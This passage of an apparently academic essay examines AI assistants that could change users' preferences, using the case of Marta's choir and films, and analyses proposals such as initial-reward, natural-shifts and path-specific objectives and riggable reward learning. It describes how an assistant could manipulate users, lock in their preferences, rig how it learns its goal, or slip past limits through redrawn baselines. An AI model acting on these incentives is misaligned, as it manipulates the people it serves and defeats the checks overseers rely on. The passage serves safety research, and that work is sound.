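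Antifrustrationism is also extremely pessimistic. It implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this. Dietz replies that the original case for the reactive view did not depend on such pessimism. He adds that antifrustrationism still makes well-being depend on how much of a certain state a person has, but the state is frustration, an objective evil, rather than satisfaction, an objective good.

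His other formulations count satisfaction as good but exclude some desires. One excludes desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as an infomercial that makes someone want a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. This formulation conflicts with Post-Acquisition Benefit, since it implies that Marta gains nothing from her films even after she has come to love them. It also sets no limit on how many satisfied desires an assistant may create by approved methods.

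Another formulation counts only a person's actual desires, even when assessing her other possible lives. Dietz notes that it handles the hypnosis cleverly. If the woman actually wants the book, then by her actual desires she would have been equally well off with the book and without the hypnosis, so the book benefits her and the hypnosis doesn't. But this also implies that, without the hypnosis, giving her the book would have benefited her even though she didn't want it. In Marta's case, if the assistant does change her, then spending those evenings watching films would have been just as good for her even if she had still longed for the choir.

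Leaving out future desires is closer to how people often explain the reactive view, but it fails to make sense of prudence. It implies that someone who doesn't yet care about her retirement would gain nothing by saving for it, even if she knew she would want the money later. It also conflicts with Bystander Benefit, since it implies that Marta's friend would be doing her no good by saving for the projector. And it makes whether something improves a person's life as a whole depend on when we ask. Before the hypnosis, the book would not improve the woman's life, and afterwards it would, although none of the facts about her life as a whole had changed.

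Replacing a person's desires with the ones she would endorse if she were fully informed and thought carefully doesn't help. If we consult only an idealised version of her present self, we again ignore her future desires. If we also consult idealised versions of her future selves, they may well endorse what they have come to want. Marta in year five could know everything about how she came to like films and still like them.

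### A benefit for one observer and not for another

Dietz thinks the most promising formulation is what he calls Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism, which makes well-being depend on who is judging and when. From an evaluator's point of view at a given time, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what the evaluator does at that time. The hypnotist therefore can't count the woman's new desire in favour of hypnotising her, but the bystander can count it when he orders the book. The hypnotist can also count it later, when the desire exists whatever he does.

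Under this formula, Marta's assistant rightly can't justify changing her by pointing to the satisfaction of desires it would create. But many of the desires her natural selves would have also depend on its choice, because they will exist only if it leaves her alone. It would have to ignore the satisfaction of those desires as well, and rely mainly on what she wants now. The formula also applies to only one decision at a time. If the assistant accidentally gives her a slight liking for films, showing her films then benefits her. If each film strengthens the liking, the assistant can go on changing her while serving desires that already exist.

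Dietz himself raises different problems. On the reactive view, a person's well-being would vary from one observer to another, and could change from day to day as people gained or lost the power to influence her. Marta's friend, who can't prevent the cultivation, should regard it as good for her. If Marta can't prevent it either, she should regard it as good for herself even beforehand, but the assistant, which can prevent it, should not. An assistant that declined to change her would be overruling her own correct view of her interests, which is the kind of paternalism the reactive view was supposed to prevent.

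Another response is to accept the proactive view of well-being and restrict reasons for acting instead. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, argues that looking after oneself needn't mean maximising one's total satisfaction. In his version of Arneson's example, a man who hopes for Olympic-level success in sport would have mixed results, but a pill could make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey accepts that the pill would make him better off overall, but denies that the man has a self-interested reason to take it, because such reasons come from what he would want independently of taking it.

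For an assistant, this would mean serving the desires that Marta has apart from its intervention. Dorsey is less strict about desires that a person hardly cares about. He suggests that changing an unattainable whim may be reasonable, and that such a whim may not be the kind of desire that matters for well-being. An assistant could then help Marta get over a passing wish for a sports car, but not her loyalty to her friends.

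Dietz objects that Dorsey's example doesn't support separating well-being from self-interest in this way. If, as Dorsey thinks, it would be a tragedy for the man to settle for shuffleboard, that is surely because he would be worse off. This seems right. Anyone who is confident that Cultivate makes Marta's life better for her will find it hard to explain why an assistant concerned only with her good should refuse it.

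There may still be reasons against changing her that don't concern her well-being, such as respect for her autonomy or her own wish to be true to herself. Dietz thinks someone who accepts the proactive view can appeal to these reasons, but they must be weighed against the benefit to her. On that view, the assistant should change her if the gain in satisfaction is large enough.

### Judging a life by how it feels to lead it

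Bykvist's own theory gives a similar result for Marta, but for a different reason. On his theory, we compare two lives by how much a person would favour each if she led it. What she thinks of lives she doesn't lead is irrelevant. He calls this thinking diagonally, because in a table with one row for each possible self and one column for each life, the scores that count lie on the diagonal.

He supports it with two examples. In the first example, a person would rate both of two possible lives at −20 if she led the first life, and both at 20 if she led the second. Neither self prefers one life to the other, but the second life is plainly better because she would love it and would detest the first.

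The second example is more controversial. If she leads life A, she scores A at 0 and life B at −2. If she leads B, she scores A at 8 and B at 6. She would prefer A either way, but Bykvist thinks that B is better for her, because she would be neutral about her life in A and pleased with her life in B. If she regretted not leading A, the regret would already have lowered her score for B. He also argues that missing a better life is not in itself bad in the life she has.

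Bykvist's theory favours Cultivate by 9 to 6 when applied to Marta's later years. It ignores the 2 that her natural selves give Cultivate, because they would never lead that life. It also favours influence in Carroll and colleagues' example, where both selves would rather the AI did nothing. If we treat the scores in that example as ratings of whole lives, the influenced self rates her life 20 and the natural self rates hers only 5. Carroll and colleagues took the selves' agreement as a reason to leave the person alone, but Bykvist's theory gives it no weight.

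McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees with the solution in its broadest form. If a choice will create one of two selves whose preferences about that choice conflict, he writes, a prudent person creates the one with the higher well-being. This principle is compatible with different views of what well-being is. Someone who thinks friendship is good for Marta whether or not she wants it could accept the principle and still choose Leave. But if her well-being depends only on how she feels about her life, the principle is an argument for cultivating her.

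An assistant's developers couldn't simply adopt Bykvist's theory, though, because he deliberately leaves out two things that matter here. His model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, so it can't represent a present self who objects to what a later self will enjoy. He also says that the theory doesn't deal with creating and satisfying new desires. And he assumes that the preferences are already rational, autonomous and authentic, but critics of the assistant would deny that this is true of Marta's taste for films.

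He replies to the objection that nobody can compare one self's enthusiasm with another's. He suggests asking how strongly each self prefers her life to something that leaves her indifferent, and then comparing the strengths of those preferences. But this is still a comparison between selves, and a stronger preference could reflect either a better life or a self who has become easier to please.

### Attitudes that would exist anyway

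St. Jules argues that greater satisfaction can't make up for replacing a person's attachments. If Arneson prefers to keep Sam and his friends, forcing the pill on him is worse for him by the attitudes he has or would otherwise have had. On St. Jules's preference-affecting view, that loss counts, and satisfying newly created attitudes can't outweigh it. St. Jules bases this on a version of the Platinum Rule, which says we should treat others as they would have us treat them. We follow that rule throughout Arneson's life if we leave him alone, but we break it when we force the pill on him, even if he later approves.

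One could object that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A child may not know how she will feel later, and a young adult may care too little about her old age. St. Jules accepts that others can sometimes judge better in such cases, because the person is neglecting attitudes that she has or will have. The pill is different because the attitudes in its favour will never exist if Arneson doesn't take it, so he neglects nobody by refusing.

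The view also gives an assistant a stronger reason to protect Marta than a ban on manipulation would. A ban might stop the assistant from changing her without giving it a reason to stop another company's assistant from doing so. St. Jules also asks what the ban would be for if the change really were better for her. Saying that we can't compare her old attitudes with her new ones doesn't help either. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules points out that we would then seem to have no reason to prevent the accident.

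The argument about attitudes that never exist also works in reverse. If the assistant cultivates Marta, her natural selves won't exist, so it won't have neglected them either. To keep the argument from supporting both options equally, the view has to give special standing to the attitudes that she already has or to those that would exist whatever the assistant did. St. Jules mentions both possibilities, along with others that also give some weight to attitudes that depend on the choice. The first two count Marta's present objection and favor Leave, but they have trouble with a present self who would happily choose a life that her later self would hardly value, like Pettigrew's reluctant parent. They also give an assistant no direct reason to help a lonely user develop new interests unless she already wants some.

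A hybrid view would count total satisfaction but give extra weight to losses as judged by the attitudes a person already has. For Marta, this gives her present self a fixed extra weight, which stops protecting her if she has enough years ahead. St. Jules rejects the hybrid for a different reason, which is that it still imposes something on people that they don't want.

### Desires that fit their objects

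Someone who finds the proactive view too permissive and the reactive view too restrictive could instead say that some desires are worth more than others, which is the approach *The Desire Machine* defends. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and a belief is fitting if it is true. Similarly, a desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting. A person's well-being is then the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. The machine's users want everything that happens, including every injustice, and never take up a project of their own. On this view, they have more satisfied desires than before, but those desires add little to their well-being.

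The paper first rejects a more modest test, which counts a change of desires as rational if it makes them more coherent. The machine would fail this test because it replaces a person's desires all at once. But much of growing up would fail it too, and someone with no desires at all would pass. The test also wouldn't rule out an assistant that changed Marta slowly, since each small step might fit well enough with what she already wanted.

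The fittingness view can explain why the drug and the red tree seem worthless while a new hobby doesn't. For Marta, the result depends on how much less worthwhile her new evenings are. Suppose we keep her present self's scores, multiply each cultivated self's 9 by a weight *f*, and give the natural selves' desires a weight of 1. Cultivate then scores 2 + 45*f* against 36 for Leave, so it loses if *f* is below about three quarters. Singing with friends may be worth that much more than watching films alone, but this isn't obvious, and enjoying a good film alone is very different from approving of injustice.

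The theory's drawback is that well-being no longer depends only on what a person wants. The paper softens this by allowing that what is worth wanting can differ between individuals, so dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. An assistant would still have to judge which of Marta's desires are fitting for her, and it might be wrong or biased toward the evenings it supplies.

Even an assistant with perfect judgement might change what people want. If friendship and music are more worth wanting than films, it could benefit a contented film lover by gradually turning her into a choir singer, even though she would have objected at the start. Whether a desire is fitting depends on its object and on the person who has it, so an assistant that cultivates good desires in her helps her as much as if she had found them herself.

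## Can the vote be limited to preferences the assistant did not influence?

Developers may never agree on whether films or friendship are better for Marta, but they could try to count only the preferences that the assistant did not influence. The assistant would then gain nothing by producing cultivated selves, because their approval wouldn't count. Courts similarly exclude a confession that the police obtained by threats, even though it might be true. To apply such a rule, developers have to define which preferences are free of the assistant's influence. The definitions researchers have proposed either let some harmful influence through or also rule out helpful influence.

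### Letting the first self score everything

The simplest rule counts only the self who exists when the assistant starts work. Carroll and colleagues call it the initial reward objective:

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, and every later step is scored by the preferences she had then, however much she has since changed. Developers come close to this objective if they model what a person wants and then train a system to score highly on that model over a long period. Marta currently prefers Leave, so the assistant would leave her alone. It also seems to have no incentive to change her, since changing what she wants would not change the scores.

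The rule works badly if Marta changes her mind on her own. Suppose in year three she grows tired of the choir and wants to spend her evenings learning to sail. If her first self thought sailing a waste of time, then under the rule the assistant should keep arranging choir practice. It should also discourage her interest in sailing, since she is more likely to attend practice if she no longer wants to sail. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that an AI keeps a person's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed.

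Under this limit, if the AI in the example first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it should keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then recovered by chance, it should convert him back. A therapy chatbot trained in this way might encourage a client's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start, even if he was about to question them. Measuring people's preferences again periodically may not solve the problem, because if the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say he still wants conspiracy theories.

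An assistant can lock in a person's preferences without persuading her of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game where a person and a robot make soup. At first she cares only about the team's score and about delivering finished soups herself, but she comes to like any job she does. Putting a single onion in the pot would make her care about onions as much as deliveries. A robot serving her initial preferences therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when letting her pick one up would help the team.

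### Getting what the first self wanted

With lock-in, the person at least keeps the preferences that the rule serves. In other cases, serving those preferences changes them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. He would hate being a poet once he became one.

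Derek's first self wants the poet's life, so an assistant that serves only that self should push him into it and keep him there. As a poet, he would rate each step of his life −10, but the poet's ratings don't count, so the assistant would do the same even if he rated each step −1,000.

The same thing can happen over something as minor as drinking water. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can't change that habit, but it can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His first self's rating then rises from −1 to 0, because he drinks the amount he originally wanted. But his new self, who is anxious and still falls short of his target, rates his situation −5.

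The user of the news feed does badly under this rule too. With the illustrative numbers from earlier, her first self would score three pieces of clickbait at 24 and three pieces of ordinary news at 15, so under the rule the system should keep serving clickbait. The rule doesn't count that she stopped enjoying the feed after the first piece.

These cases suggest that an AI can have a reason to change a person's preferences even if it ignores what the changed person thinks. The first self has wishes about how the later self should live, and living that way may change what she wants. This isn't limited to poets, since parenthood, a demanding job or a move abroad can also change a person's preferences.

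### Counting the selves who would have existed anyway

One way to avoid lock-in is to count the preferences that the person would have developed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

As before, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. At each step, the formula takes every state of mind the person could have been in by then if the AI had done nothing. It averages the scores she would have given in those states, weighting each score by the probability of that state.

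For Marta, this means counting her present self and her five natural selves, who together give Leave 36 and Cultivate 12. The rule also gives the right answer about sailing. If she would have taken it up without the assistant's influence, her natural selves from year three onwards want to sail, and the assistant should help her find a boat.

The rule fails when a person will come to harm if the assistant does nothing. Suppose Marta has begun to bet online and will become addicted if the assistant stands by. Her present self is alarmed by this and gives 1 to Stand by and 8 to Help. If the assistant did nothing, her later selves would be absorbed in gambling and resent interference, so they would give 6 to Stand by and 2 to Help.

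| Who votes | Stand by | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 1 | 8 |
| Five later selves without help | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Total | 31 | 18 |

The assistant should therefore stand by. If it helped, her later selves might each give Help a 9, but their votes wouldn't count because they would exist only through the assistant's influence. The rule protects the addiction from the assistant just as it protected Marta's friendships.

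The rule can also require the assistant to help her gamble rather than just stand by. Once her later selves' preferences count, the assistant has a reason to open betting accounts for her and find better odds. And if a chance remark by the assistant put her off gambling, the rule would still count the preferences of the gambler she would otherwise have become, so the assistant would be acting against her actual wishes.

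*Constructive Alignment* accepts a similar point about its own proposals. It argues that comparing an intervention with no intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but is not enough where a person's existing course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. Intervention may then be necessary to preserve her ability to direct her own life. But someone has to judge which existing courses are harmful, and counting natural selves was appealing because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

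The rule doesn't help Derek or the news reader either. If the assistant left Derek alone, he would remain unfulfilled and long to be a poet, so all the selves who count want him to become one. The reader would have kept trusting the feed if it had shown her only ordinary news, and her trusting selves all score clickbait higher. In both cases, the AI changes the person to please selves who would have existed only if it had left that person unchanged.

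### Forbidding any change

Since an AI can influence people even when it counts only natural preferences, we could forbid the influence directly. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the constrained real-time objective, the person's actual selves score each step as it happens, but the AI may use only policies that leave the development of her preferences exactly as it would have been:

maximise Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

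subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

This rules out Cultivate before anyone votes, because Cultivate would change what Marta wants. It also deals with the cases of Derek and the news reader. The table shows the best policy under each of the three objectives in four of Carroll and colleagues' examples, assuming Bob starts as his usual self and Diana, who has the AI personal trainer, starts tired.

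| | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave on the couch |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave on the couch |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Ordinary news | Leave on the couch |

Forbidding preference change gives the most cautious answer in every column. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI can then do only what it would have done by default. Diana, for example, never gets her workout, although she would be glad of it once she had started.

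The rule would also make some useful products pointless. As Carroll and colleagues note, people may use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot because it will influence them. A good literature teacher hopes her pupils will come to want different books. A therapist who treats a phobia tries to change what the patient wants to avoid. Under the rule, Marta's assistant couldn't help her stop gambling, even if she begged it to, because without its help she would have gone on wanting to gamble.

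Read literally, the rule forbids even more, because θ also covers moods and beliefs. An assistant that cheered Marta up or told her that a concert had been cancelled would break it. Developers could limit the rule to preferences, but only if they could separate those from the rest of θ.

A less severe version would permit some change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes to measure the distance between what the person would on average want under the AI's policy and what she would on average want under a chosen baseline policy:

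Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The AI must keep this gap within a limit δ at every step and keep the sum of the gaps over the whole period within a budget B. If we measure Marta's attachment to the choir on a scale from 0 to 100, δ might be 5 points.

This allows some teaching and some therapy, but the limits depend on the size of a change, not on whether it is good. A limit loose enough to let an assistant cure a gambling addiction might also let it end a friendship. The budget also counts a lasting change repeatedly, because the paper adds up the gap over every period. If the assistant gave Marta a single lasting push of 5 points, it would use 5 points every month and exhaust a budget of 60 in a year, even if she was delighted with the result.

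Comparing averages leaves another gap in the protection. An assistant could make Marta equally likely to become devoted to the choir or bored with it, while leaving her average attachment the same as if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues' stricter condition would rule this out, because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her preferences could develop.

### Removing the reward for changing her

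Perhaps it is acceptable for the assistant to change Marta so long as it has nothing to gain by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method based on this idea. The method is applied to "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs or preferences. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy for someone to do harm by deliberately altering it.

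They begin by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. When Marta's assistant chooses a film, the choice affects how her evening goes, which affects the score she gives it. The choice also affects what she will like in future, which affects her later scores. A path-specific objective rewards the assistant only for effects that don't pass through her preferences. For an action *a*, the score is:

U(a, Z_ā)

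where Z_ā is how her preferences would have developed if the assistant had taken a default action ā instead. The assistant gets credit for everything *a* does in the world, but the calculation treats her preferences as if it had done ā.

This removes what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the term with a thought experiment in which an agent can choose its effect on one outcome separately from its effects on everything else. If that choice would affect the agent's score, the agent has an incentive to control the outcome. Under a path-specific objective, the choice of Marta's future preferences wouldn't affect the assistant's score, because the calculation replaces whatever the assistant chose with Z_ā.

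Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gets it there late and earns a reward of 1. A short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person would still be on the path whatever it did. Pushing the person then adds no reward, so the robot takes the long route.

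If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the same robot takes the short route, even if it caused the fall by accident, because using the clear path does no further harm. When Farquhar and colleagues had the robot act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in and then took the short route, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43.

For Marta, everything depends on how the designers estimate Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

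- They can simulate how her preferences would develop under a policy they trust.
- They can use a general rule about how such preferences usually develop.
- They can hold her preferences fixed at their present value.

If the trusted policy is to leave her alone, her natural selves in effect do the scoring, and Leave wins by 36 to 12. If the designers hold her preferences fixed, her present self does the scoring. The method therefore gives the same results as counting natural selves or the first self, and it has some of the same problems. An assistant with this objective would still push Derek into poetry, because neither estimate includes his later misery.

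The method improves on a ban. Suppose Marta asks for piano lessons and comes to love the piano. The assistant gets no credit for her new love, but the method doesn't forbid it, so the assistant can go on teaching her. The method works less well for therapy. If treatment makes a patient healthier by reducing her wish to drink, the benefit passes through her preferences, so the assistant gets no reward for the effect she came for.

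Removing the assistant's incentive to influence preferences also doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people already think for themselves and are used to others trying to influence them in many directions.

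Their own experiment shows that users' interests can still change without stability. It used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' study, in which users become more interested in any topic they see. The recommender was allowed to build users' loyalty by serving them well, but it got no credit for changing their interests. Over 100 runs, each of the three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some change, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

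Marta's assistant could have the same effect. It might suggest a film each evening because she will like it that evening, and receive no reward for what she comes to want later. If watching films increases her taste for them, she could still end up leaving the choir. Farquhar and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that the content a person finds most interesting also radicalises her.

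Nobody can measure the quantity the assistant is supposed to maximise. An evening of films affects both how Marta rates her evening and what she comes to like, but the calculation needs a world in which the films affect her rating and not her tastes. Designers can create that world in a simulation, but beyond a single step they can't estimate the effect from experiments on real people without further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of Marta's life are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical question.

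### Learning what she wants without steering the answer

An assistant usually has to find out what a person wants, and it can influence the answer by choosing what to ask and when. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its goal while already pursuing it. They look for conditions under which the agent can't steer its learning towards an easier goal.

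Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and will accept the advice of whichever parent she asks. Banking would earn her a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and medicine only 1 by the doctor's. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift the expected result in this way.

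To state the definition, let *h* be the full record of what the agent does and observes, and let e(h) be the average of the goals it might settle on after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h),

Σₕ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point that the agent could reach.

The process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stronger condition, which is that the agent is only discovering something already settled by the world it is in. Let μ be a possible world, described fully enough to include how everyone in it would answer every question. There must then be some fixed probability of each goal R in each world, such that

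P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but not which goal is right in μ. The child's case can satisfy both conditions, only one, or neither, depending on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
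| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Riggable |

If she thinks all four combinations are equally likely, she has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so she can't change the odds by choosing which one to ask. But in the worlds where the parents disagree, her choice of parent still decides her career. If her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process could be uninfluenceable only if both were the right answer.

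Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and a weaker form of the reverse holds. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average results, provided we allow a wide enough range of possible worlds. The agent's best behaviour is the same under both, but the counterpart may use strange goals. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", it gives her a goal of one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

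Being unriggable therefore gives little protection by itself. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which side it plays and make it want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which result it will want, so that it will want its own side to lose. The chance that it will want White to win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

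Riggable learning can also lead a learner to choose an option that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose that asking her mother costs the child 1 point by either standard. She will still ask her mother, because she would get 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her father would have scored higher by both standards. Any riggable process can produce this kind of loss if someone relabels the goals in a suitable way.

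Armstrong and colleagues also ran the example as a small computer simulation, in which each move lowers the score by 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent never asked. Without an answer, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9. By the goal both parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. An assistant that expects Marta to say "choir" could have the same reason not to ask her how she wants to spend her evenings.

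The proposed remedy is to tie the goal to an answer that the agent can't affect. For example, an agent could be told to pursue a goal written in an envelope. If it must pursue the goal written there an hour ago, it can't change the answer. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own goal. But if it must pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the simulation, an agent that pursued the answer the mother would have given went straight to the right career.

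### If there is no answer to discover

The condition that the agent can only discover the right goal, not change it, suits a child whose parents have already made up their minds. It is harder to apply to Marta, because what she will want in year five may depend on how she spends the years before it. If so, the assistant has no independent fact about her future wants to discover. Designers can still make the process uninfluenceable, but they have to base it on a different fact, such as what Marta wants today or what she would have wanted if nobody had switched the assistant on. The first choice brings back lock-in, and the second would have the assistant serve the gambler.

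Sometimes even these facts are missing. Suppose the assistant could suggest a pottery class to Marta, who has no view about pottery today and would never form one without the assistant. There would then be no uninfluenced preference about pottery to count in the vote.

Asking her can also create the preference. *Constructive Alignment* draws on decades of psychological research to argue that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Choosing an option can also lead a person to value it more, especially if her preference was weak to begin with.

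This puts an assistant in a position like that of the child with two parents. If Marta would say "choir" on her way home from a good rehearsal and "films" on a wet evening after work, the assistant can choose her answer by choosing when to ask. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to decide beforehand which wording and moment count. They could do this sensibly, perhaps by asking in several ways on several days and combining the answers, but they would still be deciding whom to listen to, as with the decision in the simulation to treat the mother as right.

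Armstrong and colleagues accept that a good deal must "be sorted out rigorously in advance", and that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it is running. This is a serious drawback for an assistant. People discover what they want partly by seeing what they get, so Marta needs to be able to correct the assistant as it works. But the more her corrections can change the assistant's goal, the more it can gain by influencing them.

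### What counts as doing nothing?

Several of these rules rely on an inaction baseline. This is easy to identify in Marta's case, because the assistant can let her go on seeing her friends. Other systems have no obvious way of doing nothing; a news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by readers' votes might show it, but they say this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the reader's disillusionment would count as natural, and a feed that kept her trust would count as influencing her.

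Even for a personal assistant, inaction could mean that Marta never had an assistant, that hers stops working today, or that it goes on doing routine tasks but makes no suggestions. These have different effects once she depends on it. After it has kept her diary and arranged her meetings for five years, she might lose more friendships if it is switched off than if it is left on. Compared with a sudden shutdown, the assistant could then influence her a great deal and still seem to protect her friendships.

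*Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. For Marta's assistant, it might be a tactful friend who helps her plan her week. Comparing every system with silence would be too cautious, since tutors and friends influence people all the time. But someone has to choose which tutor to use for the comparison, and a strict tutor would produce different pupils from an indulgent one. A developer could pick whichever made its own system look harmless.

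The choice becomes harder when many companies offer assistants, because a natural self is free only of one particular assistant's influence. Suppose that if Marta's assistant did nothing, a rival company's assistant would give her the same taste for evenings at home. Her natural selves would then be her present self and five film lovers. Cultivate wins by 47 to 11 on their scores, so under a rule that counts those selves, her assistant should choose Cultivate.

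The rival's assistant can make the same calculation. Each can truthfully say that Marta would have lost interest in the choir anyway, although together they are the whole reason she did. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, neither has influenced her, because her preferences develop just as they would have if that assistant had done nothing. A ban on changing the course of her preferences would make matters worse, because her own assistant would break it by trying to protect her from the rival.

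To avoid this, researchers would have to compare against a world in which every assistant did nothing. That comparison gives the right answer about Marta, but it becomes harder to make as assistants spread. They could recruit people who don't use assistants, but those people's friends, employers and newspapers would, and people who refuse assistants may be unusual in other ways. Data from before assistants existed would slowly go out of date. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about influence when inaction is especially hard to define. But designers can't use the rules to decide how cautious to be, because the rules measure influence by comparison with inaction.

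### Redrawing the baseline

Designers also have to decide when the comparison begins. Suppose Marta's attachment to the choir is 100 and would stay there if the assistant left her alone, and the assistant may reduce it to no more than 5 per cent below the baseline. If the designers set the baseline once, at the start, the assistant can never push her attachment below 95. If they reset it each month to her current attachment, the assistant can take off another 5 per cent every month.

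| Time since the start | Lowest attachment with a baseline set once | Lowest attachment with a baseline redrawn monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95 | 95 |
| 1 year | 95 | 54 |
| 2 years | 95 | 29 |
| 6 years | 95 | 2 |

A tolerated loss of 5 per cent a month leaves 54 per cent after a year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54) and almost nothing after six years, even though the assistant passes every monthly check. *Constructive Alignment* describes its limit on the gap at each step as a limit on the speed of change. That is all the formula limits if the baseline is redrawn, but if the baseline is set once, it also caps how far she can ever be from where she would have been.

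Path-specific objectives set a new baseline at every decision. Farquhar and colleagues' formulas predict how the person's preferences would develop from their current state, which already includes any effect the system has had on them. A robot that has accidentally knocked someone into the river plans its next move taking the person's being in the river as the starting point. Similarly, if a few film suggestions have slightly weakened Marta's interest in the choir, the next prediction starts from that weaker interest. The assistant has no incentive to weaken it further, but small accidental changes can add up, and nothing in the objective reverses them.

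If the baseline were set only once, the designers would have to predict in year one what Marta would want in year six, and the prediction would get worse with time. She might fall ill, have a child or move to another city. If the baseline ignored such events, the assistant would be holding her to the preferences of someone whose life had gone differently, which is close to lock-in.

A better baseline would keep the original starting point and update it only for events the assistant didn't cause. It would include Marta's illness but leave out the films. But the two kinds of event are hard to separate. Suppose her closest friend in the choir moves away, and Marta then loses interest in singing. The friend may have left for a job, or she may have been more willing to leave because Marta had stopped coming to rehearsals. To decide whether the loss of interest belongs in the baseline, someone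 would have to know how much the assistant contributed to the friend's departure.

Even this baseline would need a record of what Marta wanted before she had the assistant, kept through every update and change of supplier. Without that record, each new version would be measured against whatever she wanted on the day it arrived, and a company could truthfully report a loss of no more than 5 per cent each time.

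## Should every self who might exist have a veto?

If developers can't reliably tell which of Marta's preferences the assistant has influenced, they could require the assistant to get the approval of more than one of her selves, perhaps every self she could become, before changing her.

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". The test requires the approval of only one self, the one who exists after the nudge. It depends only on what she would say if she had all the evidence and no irrational habits of mind, so nobody has to ask her.

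Somebody has to decide which habits of mind are irrational. Suppose a government nudges a man to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200, and he cares far less about his retired self than about his present one. If that attitude is irrational, his idealised self wouldn't have it and would probably welcome the nudge. If it is reasonable, his idealised self may not welcome the nudge. Pettigrew thinks the person's own view of rationality should nearly always determine whether such an attitude counts as irrational.

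A person can be glad she made a choice and still wish she had made it without a nudge. Pettigrew therefore thinks the test should be whether she is glad of the nudge as well as the choice. This test protects people who object to any steering, but only if they still object afterwards.

### When the influence produces the judge

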